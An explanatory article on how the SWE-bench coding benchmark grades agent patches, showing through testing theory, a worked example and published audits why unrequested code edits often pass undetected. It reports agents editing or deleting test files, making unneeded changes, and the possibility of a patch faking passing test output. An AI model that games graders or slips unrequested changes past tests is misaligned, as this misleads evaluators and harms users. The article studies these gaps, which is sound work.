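# What fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests can detect about unrequested code edits

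## How a coding benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each of its 2,294 tasks is a real problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and the AI system has to change the project's code to fix the problem. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected the tasks from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects' code. The systems that attempt them today are mostly coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A widely used subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three software developers reviewed each of these for a clear description and suitable tests.

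SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests, which are short pieces of code that call part of the project and compare the result with what a developer expects. An agent that fixes the reported problem and also rewrites a neighbouring function gets full marks as long as the tests pass. Whether the rewrite affects the grade depends on which tests the benchmark runs and what they compare.

### From a bug report to a task

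A project on GitHub lives in a repository, which stores its files and their history as a series of commits, or saved snapshots. People report bugs and ask for features in issues. To resolve an issue, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 93,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited at least one test file, which left 11,407 candidates. After they installed each project and ran its tests, 2,294 remained.

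A script splits each pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word like "test" or "testing" in their path form the test patch. All other changes form the developer patch, which the paper calls the gold patch and the benchmark uses as its reference solution. Because the script sorts changes only by file path, the developer patch includes all the pull request's other changes, even those the issue doesn't mention.

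One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Its napoleon extension has a setting, napoleon_use_param, that affects how it formats lists of parameters. In the issue, a user reports that the extension does not format the heading "Other Parameters" properly when the setting is on. The user includes the code that seems to be at fault, examples that reproduce the error, and package versions.

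### What the agent gets and what it hands in

The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the maintainers merged the pull request. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, it does not get the developer patch, the test patch or the selection of tests that will decide the grade. Anyone can download all of these with the dataset, and in its guide to the data SWE-bench only warns people who want to solve the problem not to look at the developer patch.

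A repository's history can reveal the answer to the agent. For one task from the web framework Django, the set-up script that Epoch AI reproduces copies the whole repository, resets it to a single commit and removes the link to the online original, but traces of later commits can survive. In its own runs, Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the issue and blocks network access. Its prompt also tells the model not to modify the tests, because the project's own tests will grade the solution. Without that warning, a model might reorganise the code sensibly, for instance by renaming a method, and still fail.

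When the agent has finished, it submits a patch, a text file that lists lines to remove and lines to add. An example in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* replaces only one line of sympy, a program for symbolic mathematics, to add AttributeError to a list of error types. The patch contains everything the agent changed, including any edits beyond the fix, and the benchmark accepts or rejects it as a whole.

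### Where the two sets of tests come from

Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests for each task before any model attempted it. They reset the project to the old commit, installed it and applied the test patch, which added the developer's new and revised tests but left the code being tested unchanged. They ran the tests and recorded the results, then applied the developer patch and ran the same tests again. Each test thus has one of four possible pairs of results.

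| Before the developer patch | After the developer patch | Name | Does it count towards the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | No |
| Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass | Yes, as a check that the issue is fixed |
| Pass | Fail | Pass-to-fail | No |
| Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass | Yes, as a check that old behaviour survives |

The benchmark keeps the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, which together make up the task tests. It drops tests that fail even with the developer patch, which is the reference solution, because an agent's failure on them would mean little. These include pass-to-fail tests, which cover something the developer patch broke or deliberately changed, so an agent isn't penalized for breaking the same thing.

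A test's label depends only on its results in the two runs, although the names can suggest otherwise. A test that the developer wrote for the issue counts as pass-to-pass if the old code already passed it. An old test counts as fail-to-pass if the developer changed its expected output and the old code no longer matches. Both runs include only the test files that the pull request edited, as Wang, Pradel and Liu point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), so tests elsewhere in the project are left out.

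A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test to enter the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues also excluded tasks whose first run produced an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that only the developer patch introduces, and an agent could hardly guess its name from the issue. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, for a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines. The averages are higher, with 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and 120.8 tests in all, because some tasks have thousands of tests.

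### From test results to a verdict

To grade an agent patch, the benchmark starts from a fresh copy of the project inside a container, an isolated environment with the right version of Python and the packages the project needs. The current code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents, first tries up to four commands in turn to apply the patch. If none of them works, the attempt ends without a grade. Otherwise, a script runs the tests and writes their output to a log. Grading also resets the test files, so an agent's changes to tests do not alter the result, as Goel, Steenhoek and Hu note in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026).

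The grading code then reads the name and status of each test from the log. A patch could in principle print lines that look like passing tests, so the code also discards any run where the test command exited with an error code but the log shows no failed tests.

What remains is a comparison with the two lists. Write F for the fail-to-pass tests of a task, P for its pass-to-pass tests and p for the agent patch. Then:

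resolved(p) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes on the original code with p applied, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark calls a patch that gets a 1 "resolved", and a system's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The grading code counts a test as failed if it is missing from the log. It also counts a skipped test as failed if the test is fail-to-pass, but not if it is pass-to-pass, so an unrequested edit that causes a pass-to-pass test to be skipped does not lower the agent's score. If a task has no pass-to-pass tests, the patch gets full marks for preserving old behaviour by default. The code labels an agent patch "extra credit" if it passes a fail-to-fail test, but this does not affect the verdict.

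Jimenez and colleagues ran the Sphinx task on SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks. SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The developer patch checks the setting first. One of the tests, test_parameters_with_class_reference, checks the documentation Sphinx produces when the setting is off. That test failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

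In an appendix, the same researchers name the different ways a patch can fall short. A patch that passes every fail-to-pass test but fails some pass-to-pass test is "Breaking Resolved", meaning the agent fixed the issue but broke something else. A patch that passes every pass-to-pass test but only some of the fail-to-pass tests is "Partially Resolved". A patch that passes no fail-to-pass tests and fails some pass-to-pass test is a "Regression". The headline score counts all of these as failures.

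### Unrequested, unneeded and harmful edits

An unrequested edit is a change that the request neither asks for nor requires. In SWE-bench, the request is the issue text. Changes that the fix needs, such as a new import or an update to a function that calls the repaired one, are not unrequested edits, even if the issue does not mention them.

Goel and colleagues define an unneeded edit as a change that one can revert without making any task test fail. Their method reverts the edits in a patch one at a time, and they caution that code that isn't needed to pass the tests may still serve the developer's intent. Running the tests shows whether an edit is unneeded, but one has to read the issue to find out whether it is unrequested, and the answers can differ.

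*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the plotting library seaborn in which no test checks part of the requested change. The issue asks for PolyFit, a function that fits curves to data, to handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values, so a patch can pass without handling missing values in x alone, which the issue also requires. One agent's patch passed the test even though it raises an error in that case.

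Tests can also require changes that the issue didn't request. Brand and Denain mention an issue about negative hours whose tests require a change to the handling of negative minutes as well. On a strict reading, the issue doesn't ask for that change, so they counted the task as flawed, though they acknowledged that they were being deliberately strict.

Whether an unrequested edit does harm is also a separate question from whether a test detects it. Suppose an agent working on the Sphinx task also corrects a spelling mistake in a comment further down the file. The user did not ask for the correction, no test depends on it, and it does no damage. SWE-Llama's patch also went beyond the request, which concerned only the case where the setting is on, but it produced wrong documentation for anyone who had the setting off. A test happened to cover that case. Without that test, the patch would have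 done the same damage to users but might have passed.

SWE-bench is designed to check whether the agent's patch fixes the issue and preserves existing behaviour. Its website describes the fail-to-pass tests as the primary signal, and Jimenez and colleagues added the pass-to-pass tests to catch patches that break what already worked. The agent receives the issue text, but the grading does not use it, and no step checks whether the issue calls for each change in the patch.

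No grading step compares the agent patch with the developer patch line by line. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately based the grade only on running the code, so that any working solution could count even if it differed from the developer's. They did not think such a grade was sufficient, and warned that code from language models is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code even when it runs correctly.

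Similarity to the developer patch would be a poor measure of whether an agent kept to the request. In the examples that Jimenez and colleagues examined closely, many developer patches went well beyond the reported bug, making structural improvements in anticipation of future problems. A similarity score would reward an agent for making the same unrequested edits and penalize one that fixed only the bug.

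## What has to happen for a test to fail on an extra edit

An agent patch can change what a program does without making any task test fail. For an edit to make a test fail, four things have to happen in order: the test runs the edited code, the edit alters the program's state, the altered state reaches an output, and the test checks that output.

Software-testing researchers worked out these conditions for bugs. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) described a way to estimate how often each of three events happens: execution, infection (a change in the program's state) and propagation (an effect on the output). Later researchers, including Ammann, Li and Offutt, added the test's own check as a fourth condition and called the result the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

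The model also works for changes that are not bugs. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) applies it to an experiment that emptied whole functions and reran the tests. The paper compares the program with and without the change, and one can make the same comparison for an agent's edit, whether it is harmful, harmless or an improvement.

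### The four conditions

Reachability means the test executes the edited code. A test runs only the functions it calls, directly or through other functions, and inside them only the branches its inputs lead to.

Infection means that the edit alters the program's state, which is the set of values its variables hold at a given moment. Propagation means that the difference lasts until it affects an output. A tiny program for finding the smaller of two numbers, A and B, shows how these conditions depend on a test's inputs. The program stores A as the provisional answer, replaces it with B if B is smaller, and returns the result. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out which inputs expose a mutant, or artificially altered copy, that stores B at the start instead of A:

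- Reachability: always true, because every run executes the changed line.
- Infection: A ≠ B. With 3 and 3, the program stores 3 either way.
- Propagation: B is not smaller than A. With A = 5 and B = 3, the mutant stores 3 too early, but the original program would have switched to 3 anyway.

These conditions are all met only when B is larger than A. With A = 3 and B = 5, the mutant returns 5 instead of 3. Any number of tests with B smaller than A would run the changed line without failing.

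In larger programs, the altered value may pass through several functions before something cancels it. Vera-Pérez and colleagues give the example of a Java class for sets, in which the function intersect first calls isEmpty to check whether there is anything to compare. When they made isEmpty always return true, intersect stopped early and returned an empty set. The only test that used it compared the sets {1} and {2}, which share no elements, so the empty set was correct and the test passed.

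Revealability means that the test checks the part of the output that changed. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example where this check is missing. A customer with 10 in the wallet pays a monthly fee of 10, and the program activates the membership. The mutant then cancels the membership because the wallet is at zero, whereas the original cancels only when the wallet is below zero. The test checks that the payment succeeded and that the wallet holds 0, but it doesn't check the membership, so it passes even though the customer has paid and is no longer a member.

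A test can also fail without reaching an assertion, if an edit makes the code raise an error that nothing handles. In the ten Java projects that Du and colleagues studied, between 25% and 53% of failing runs involved a mutated function that ended abnormally, for instance with an error, the first time it ran the mutation, excluding mutants that only replace a return value. An edit that crashes the program is therefore easier to catch than one that only changes an answer. However, Li and Offutt (2017) found in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* that tests that checked only for errors revealed few failures, while tests that checked part of the program's state revealed nearly as many as tests that checked all of it.

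### The probability that a test fails

Voas and his colleagues wanted to predict how easily a program could hide bugs, so they put numbers on the conditions. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, describe the procedure for a single line of code:

1. Run the program on randomly chosen inputs and count how many of them execute the line.
2. Make a small change to the line, and count how often the state just after it differs from the original. If the line runs 1,000 times and the state differs 345 times, the estimate for infection is 0.345.
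3. Put a random value into a variable just after the line, let the program continue, and count how often the output changes. If it changes in 3 runs out of 10, the estimate for propagation is 0.3.

Voas, Miller and Payne (1993), in *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric*, multiply the three probabilities to get the chance that a bug on that line makes the program fail. They applied the method to a Boeing 737 automatic landing program with about 3,000 lines and 58 functions, simulating 2,000 landings in different winds. Only 15 functions scored above 0.01, so by this deliberately cautious estimate, a bug in any of the other 43 could show up in fewer than one landing in a hundred. NASA knew of no failures in the program, but that is weaker evidence of correctness if bugs in most of its functions can cause failures this rarely.

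With the test's own check as a further factor, the formula for one test and one edit becomes:

P(fail) = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(reveal | propagate)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that got through the previous step. *Partial Automation of Sensitivity Analysis by Mutant Schemata Approach* (Al-Khanjari, 2006) gives a three-factor version that works the same way.

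In an invented example, a test has a 0.8 chance of running the edited code. If it does, the edit has a 0.5 chance of altering the state, an altered state has a 0.6 chance of reaching an output, and the test has a 0.5 chance of checking that output. The chance that the test catches the edit is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so it would miss the edit 88% of the time, even though it probably runs the edited code.

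If ten independent tests each had a 0.12 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.72. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, for which the same calculation gives more than 0.99. If that calculation were right, the tests in a typical task would catch almost every edit of this kind.

Real tests are not independent. Voas and Miller estimate probabilities for inputs drawn at random, but developers choose test inputs by hand. Tests in the same file often share set-up code, call the same functions with similar inputs and compare the same few fields. SWE-bench increases this overlap by running only the test files that the pull request edited. If one of these tests misses an edit, the others are likely to miss it for the same reason.

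Suppose instead that, in the invented case, either all ten tests run the edited code or none do, and either all ten check the affected output or none do. Only infection and propagation still vary independently from test to test, with a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance that at least one test fails then drops from 0.72 to about 0.39, which is 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Adding more tests of the same sort can't raise it above 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because in the other 60% of cases no test both runs the edited code and checks the affected output.

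Du and colleagues measured how often the last three conditions hold. They created 43,577 mutants of their ten Java projects and analysed 1.1 million test runs that executed a mutant. Depending on the project, the mutant altered the state in 64% to 94% of runs, and the difference lasted until the end of the test in 85% to 93% of those. How often the test then failed varied much more. Among runs with a lasting difference, 60% to 95% failed in nine of the projects, but only about 29% failed in jline-reader, a library for command-line input.

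The kind of change also makes a large difference. Mutants that moved a boundary, for example from "less than" to "at most", altered the state in only 29% of runs, because the two versions differ only for inputs exactly on the boundary. Mutants that reversed a condition altered it in 80%. When a mutant deleted a call to a function that returns no value and the effect lasted to the end of the test, the test failed only a quarter of the time. These percentages don't carry over directly to an agent's edits, which are often larger than one-spot mutations, but they show that the four factors vary even within one project.

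The formula also assumes one change at a time. Al-Khanjari cites Hamlet and Voas's remark that the model is "very simplistic" because it places each fault at a single location. An agent patch can contain several edits that interact. Suppose one edit stores years as text instead of numbers, and another converts them back just before the program prints them. The first edit alone might fail a test that the two together pass.

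### What each set of tests can flag

A test flags an edit if the test passes on the agent's patch without the edit and fails with it. If the test instead fails without the edit and passes with it, the test needs the edit. Many edits are neither flagged nor needed, because tests give the same result with or without them.

A pass-to-pass test can detect an extra edit only if the edit changes behaviour that the test checks and that the developer patch preserved. The benchmark excludes any existing test that the developer patch broke, so that test cannot affect the grade, however an agent changes the behaviour it checked.

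How many unrequested edits a pass-to-pass test can detect also depends on how strict its assertion is. If a test only checks that a function returns ten characters, it will still pass when an edit changes the output from "2024-03-05" to any other ten-character string, including a wrong one. A test that checks for exactly "2024-03-05" would fail on that edit.

If the agent's fix is correct, an extra edit can make a fail-to-pass test fail only by interfering with the requested behaviour. The edit might overwrite the repaired value later in the run, or cause an error before the program reaches the fix.

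Fail-to-pass tests with several assertions are an exception, because the benchmark records one result for the whole test. If a developer adds an assertion about the new behaviour to an old test, the test fails on the original code and becomes fail-to-pass. Its old assertions still run, so it can also fail when an edit breaks old behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose a small Python project has two functions, one that reads a date from text and one that writes a date as text.

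```python
from datetime import date

def read_date(text, dayfirst=False):
    if "-" in text:
        year, month, day = text.split("-")
    elif dayfirst:
        day, month, year = text.split("/")
    else:
        month, day, year = text.split("/")
    if len(year) == 2:
        short = int(year)
        century = 2000 if short < 69 else 1900
        year = century + short
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))

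def write_date(d):
    return d.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
```

Dates with hyphens start with the year. For dates with slashes, the dayfirst setting decides whether 05/03/2024 means 5 March or 3 May. Its default is False, so the function reads the first number as the month unless the caller sets it to True.

A user reports that read_date("") crashes and requests that it return None. The developer patch adds two lines at the top of the function, which check for empty text and return None. The benchmark task has four tests:

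- Fail-to-pass: read_date("") returns None.
- Pass-to-pass: read_date("2024-03-05") returns 5 March 2024.
- Pass-to-pass: read_date("05/03/2024", dayfirst=True) returns 5 March 2024.
- Pass-to-pass: write_date, given 5 March 2024, returns "2024-03-05".

The agent makes the same two-line fix, along with five edits that nobody requested:

- (a) It changes the separator in write_date from a hyphen to a slash.
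- (b) It changes the default of dayfirst from False to True.
- (c) It rewrites the three lines that handle two-digit years, and moves the cut-off between the centuries from 69 to 50.
- (d) It adds a new 12-line file of helper functions that no other code uses.
- (e) Just below the fix, it adds one line that removes a "Z" from the end of the text. Some formats use this letter to mark a time as UTC, the world's reference time.

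Only (a) makes a test fail. Each of the others gets past all four tests because one of the conditions does not hold.

| Edit | Condition that fails | What happens in the tests | A call that would show the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New separator | None | write_date returns "2024/03/05", and its test fails | The existing test |
| (b) New default for dayfirst | Propagation | The default is now True, but no tested result depends on it | read_date("05/03/2024") gives 5 March instead of May 3 |
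| (c) Two-digit years | Reachability | Every year in the tests has four digits, so the three lines never run | read_date("05/03/60") gives a date in 1960 instead of 2060 |
| (d) Unused file | Reachability | No test loads the file | None, because the program never uses the file |
| (e) Trimming the "Z" | Infection | The line runs, but no test input ends in "Z", so the text stays the same | read_date("2024-03-05Z") gives a date instead of an error |

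Python runs the first line of a function definition, and stores the default, when it loads the file. The tests therefore reach edit (b), and the stored default for dayfirst is now True, but no test fails. In the test with hyphens, the function takes a branch that doesn't use dayfirst. In the test with slashes, the caller passes dayfirst=True, which replaces the default. With empty text, the function returns None before dayfirst matters. A single test of a date with slashes and no explicit dayfirst would have caught the edit.

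None of the five edits goes undetected for lack of an assertion that would catch it, but edit (a) easily could have. If the write_date test had checked only that the result has ten characters, "2024/03/05" would have passed.

The fail-to-pass test detects none of the edits, because the two-line fix makes read_date return before the rest of the function runs. It could have detected a clumsier version of (e), in which the agent put the trimming line above the fix and used text[-1] to read the last character. Empty text has no last character, so Python would raise an error and the test would fail.

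The developer patch also affects which edits the tests can detect. Suppose the developer had switched write_date to slashes in the same pull request but left its test unchanged. The test would have failed after the developer patch, so the benchmark would have dropped it and (a) would have gone undetected. If the developer had also updated the test to expect slashes, it would have become a fail-to-pass test. The agent would then have had to make edit (a) to pass it, although the issue contains nothing about separators.

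In the current task, the agent patch counts as unresolved because of edit (a) alone. If the agent leaves out (a) and keeps the other four edits, the patch passes every test and counts as resolved. For users, (b) is probably the worst of the five, because code that relied on the old default now swaps the day and the month whenever both are 12 or less, without raising an error.

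## Which regression tests are run and which are left out

In the date example, a test caught the new separator in write_date. SWE-bench might not have run that test, because the benchmark skips test files that the pull request did not edit, and developers often keep tests for different parts of a project in separate files. If the write_date test had its own file, a developer fixing read_date would have had no reason to edit it, and the agent's new separator would have gone undetected.

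### How the benchmark chooses test files

Jimenez and colleagues built each task's test command by adding the paths of the files in the test patch to the project's usual command. This command runs every test in those files, old and new. An old test is therefore left out unless the developer edited the file it is in. According to *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built from the same tasks, the test patches edit only one or two files on average.

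The number of regression tests for a task depends partly on how the project arranges its tests. Tasks from the plotting library matplotlib have 242 pass-to-pass tests on average, while those from the web framework Flask have about 33.

This way of choosing test files is particularly bad at catching unrequested edits. The test files that the developer edited mostly test code close to the issue, but an unrequested edit can be anywhere in the project. The chosen tests may run distant code indirectly, but the detailed tests for that code are usually in files that the benchmark skips.

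### Tests that drop out

Even in the chosen files, a test doesn't count towards the grade if it fails with the developer patch applied, whether because of a bug in the project or something missing from the container. An agent can therefore change the behaviour that test covers without affecting the grade.

Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once before and once after applying the developer patch, which is too few runs to identify most flaky tests. A flaky test that passes both times becomes a pass-to-pass test and may later fail on a correct patch. If it fails with the developer patch, it is left out.

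Newer benchmarks repeat the runs. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran the tests several times with the developer patch and dropped any task where the tests did not pass consistently. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar rule, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) sets the number of runs at three. All three benchmarks drop the whole task, not just the flaky test. Three runs still miss many flaky tests, since a test that fails at random once in 20 runs will pass all three about 86% of the time.

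SWE-bench has also mislabelled tests because of errors in the code that reads its test logs. For Django, the code searched for lines ending in "ok" and recorded the rest of the line as the test's name. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the code could record a description such as "Regression for #9362" instead. Yu and colleagues found such labelling errors in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one Django task, the code had read 55 pass-to-pass tests incorrectly. With a corrected log reader, they identified 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted.

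### Edits to the tests themselves

Agents also change tests, usually without affecting their grade. Goel and colleagues studied 6,728 resolved patches on SWE-bench Verified and found that 81.5% edited a test file. Test files accounted for 60% of the lines the agents changed. The grading resets these files, so it ignores those changes. The original 2023 procedure applied the developer's tests before the agent's patch, so an agent's edits to the same files would have been applied on top of the developer's tests.

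The reset stops an agent from passing by deleting a test that it fails, but it also hides the deletion. Suppose an agent changes the separator in write_date and rewrites the test to expect a slash:

- If the test is in a file that the developer edited, the reset brings back the old test, which expects a hyphen. The test fails, and the benchmark rejects the patch because of the separator.
- If the test is in any other file, the benchmark doesn't run it, and accepts both the new separator and the rewritten test.

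If the agent deletes the test and leaves write_date alone, the patch passes either way, although the project has lost a check.

### Rerunning accepted patches against every test file

In a March 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues measured how much the skipped files matter. They took the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three late-2024 tools (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). For each task, they ran all the project's test files with the agent's patch and with the developer's, looking for tests that failed only with the agent's. To filter out flaky tests, they reran each of these 20 times with the developer's patch. They also excluded patches that failed only on coding style, such as spaces at the end of a line.

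| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed in the full run | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Of the 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. Resolve rates fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the three tools did not change.

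One of the failures was CodeStory's patch for the task django-13279. The issue asks Django to encode session data (what a website stores about a visitor between page views) in its older format when the setting DEFAULT_HASHING_ALGORITHM is "sha1". The patch passed the tests in the files that the developer had edited. In another file, it failed a test of _legacy_decode, the existing function that reads the older format. Wang and colleagues concluded that the patch's encoding was probably incompatible with the existing decoder.

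The issue had asked for the change in encoding, so CodeStory carried out a requested change badly. Wang and colleagues did not count how many of the 68 failures came from unrequested edits. The 7.8% therefore measures how many wrong patches the skipped files would have caught, whatever made them wrong.

A few of the 68 may also be due to chance. A test that fails at random once in 20 runs has a 36% chance of passing all 20 reruns and looking stable. On the other hand, the same researchers compared the behaviour of agent and developer patches directly and found that some wrong patches pass every test the developers wrote.

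The percentages were also measured on an earlier generation of tools. The 18 models that Goel and colleagues tested in 2026 resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the share of their accepted patches that would fail a full test run could be higher or lower than it was for the earlier tools.

### What the benchmarks run now

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes SWE-bench's official evaluation service as still grading a patch only on the tests SWE-bench selected. Running more test files would not change any verdict unless SWE-bench also added the tests in those files to each task's lists.

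SWE-Bench Pro also runs only selected test files, at least in one task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Pro*, a guide to running the benchmark, reproduces part of this task. The developer changed two test files, and the benchmark runs those and a third, test/database.js. The test names suggest that the third file loads one of the other two, so the selection stays close to the developer's changes.

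Deng and colleagues had people check the fail-to-pass tests and drop any that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description. This makes it less likely that an agent has to make an unrequested change to pass. It doesn't help catch the unrequested changes an agent makes anyway, because catching them requires tests of behaviour that the task description doesn't mention.

DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, has 113 long tasks in five programming languages. Goel and colleagues graded its patches with what they call "the task's own tests", but it is unclear from that description how much of each project the tests cover. This coverage matters more for DeepSWE than for SWE-bench Verified, because DeepSWE tasks require new features and the patches contain about six times as many separate edits.

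Other benchmarks use the whole test suite. *SWE-rebench V2* runs it before and after the developer patch, partly to detect unintended side effects. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) does the same and discards any task in which the developer patch breaks a test, whereas SWE-bench drops only the test.

### The case against running everything

Running more tests also makes it more likely that a sound patch is rejected by accident. If each of n tests fails at random with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 10,000, a sound patch would fail about 0.5% of the time with 51 tests, the median number of pass-to-pass tests, and about 63% of the time with 10,000 tests.

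Flaky tests are common enough to matter. *SWT-Bench* excluded 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, mainly because of unreliable test suites, faulty set-ups and time-outs. In some Django tasks, web requests in the tests occasionally returned a server error even though the related code had not changed. In Sphinx, the test runner blocked other programs that the set-up needed.

Another objection is that the tests take too long to run. Some tests in sympy, a symbolic mathematics program, are so slow that they timed out. A time-out can make an agent fail the task, because a missing result counts as a failure. Each system that enters SWE-bench Verified also needs up to 500 of these runs, one for each task.

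Some tests don't check what the program does. Wang and colleagues found tests that reject a file for having spaces at the end of a line or too many blank lines at the end of the file, so a patch can fix the bug and still fail them. They suggest running all the developers' tests by default, but leaving out those that don't check the program's behavior if the benchmark measures only whether the code works. Rerunning tests, as they did, helps with flaky ones but takes more computing time.

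### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Adding more tests doesn't help if they check the wrong things. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had earlier recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from this process.

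The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four main types. Some tests were too strict, requiring details the task description didn't mention. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others suggested the wrong behaviour. The fourth type was low-coverage tests, which check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher.

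OpenAI calls tests "low-coverage" when they check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The seaborn task is an example, because a patch could pass without handling missing values in x alone. The category does not cover a patch that fixes everything the issue asks for and also changes something else. A task could therefore pass this audit even if its tests check the requested feature thoroughly but nothing else in the project.

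## Behaviour changes that no test result shows

Some behaviour changes would pass even if SWE-bench ran every test in a project. In the date example, three of the unrequested edits (the new default for dayfirst, the rewritten two-digit years and the trimmed "Z") change what read_date does with some input. All three would still pass if the four tests were the project's entire suite. Different kinds of edit tend to fail different conditions among the four (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability).

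Much of the evidence comes from research on libraries, which are packages of code that other programs call. If a new version keeps a function's name and arguments but changes what it does, researchers call this a behavioural breaking change. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of 97 studies, cites a count of breaking changes in npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages. Of 1,519 changes, 1,034 (68%) were behavioural. These changes produce no compiler error and show up only when code that uses the library checks an affected value, depends on an affected side effect or relies on the old error. Most of SWE-bench's twelve projects are libraries, so an agent's unrequested edit can affect other people's programs in the same way.

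### Code that no test runs

An edit to a branch that no test enters does not meet the first condition, reachability. The two-digit years are an example, but much cruder mistakes can also go undetected in such a branch. Wang and colleagues found that CodeStory's patch for the task sympy-20801 catches errors of type SympifyError without defining that name. Python looks up the name only when an error occurs in the code that the handler protects. None of the task tests caused such an error, so the patch passed.

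Agents often edit different functions from the developer, which makes it more likely that a behaviour change will go undetected by the tests. In *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, Chen and Jiang (2024) compared the patches of the ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The top agent, Gru, resolved 226 tasks. It edited exactly the same files as the developer in 87% of them, but exactly the same functions in only 24%. Chen and Jiang warn that tests written around the developer's changes may not fully cover an agent's edits elsewhere. They didn't measure coverage, though, and a single extra function was enough to count as a mismatch.

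Tests never reach a new file that nothing imports, so they can't detect it either. In the same comparison, SWE-agent added 640 files across 459 patches when running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 578 across 434 on GPT-4o. The developers' 500 patches added one file in total, and none of the other eight agents added more than six. These counts include patches that failed to resolve the issue, and some of the new files may have been in use.

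Some files run even though no code in the project imports them:

- The test runner pytest automatically loads files named conftest.py in the folders whose tests it runs.
- Django loads the files in an application's "migrations" folder, which describe changes to its database, and normally applies them when it creates a test database.
- A new file called random.py, placed in the folder where Python starts looking for code, can replace Python's own random module.

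A mistake in one of these files can make many tests fail at once. Searching the project for imports of a new file is therefore not enough to determine whether it can affect the tests.

### Changed defaults

Tests usually miss a changed default because it fails the third condition, propagation. They missed the new default for dayfirst because the only test that used the setting supplied its own value. Tests written to check a setting often set it explicitly, but many users never do, so a new default affects those users without affecting the tests.

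In *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024) found 93 changed defaults in three Python libraries: 77 in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy. One affects SVC, a scikit-learn tool that learns to sort data into categories. Version 0.22 changed the default for its gamma setting from "auto" to "scale", which selects a different formula. The researchers wrote a short script that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics and leaves gamma unset. Its accuracy was 0.05 with the old version and 0.82 with the new one.

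The script ran without an error both times, so a test that only checked that it finished would have passed with either version. A test that set gamma itself would have passed too. The new default happened to be much better for this script, but both tests would also have passed if it had been worse by the same amount.

To see how many users such changes could affect, Montandon and colleagues searched public Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. They counted a call as vulnerable if it omitted an argument whose default had changed. For example, scikit-learn's cross_val_score tests a model on several portions of the data, and the default number of portions changed from three to five. A call that doesn't set this number with the cv argument gets the new value.

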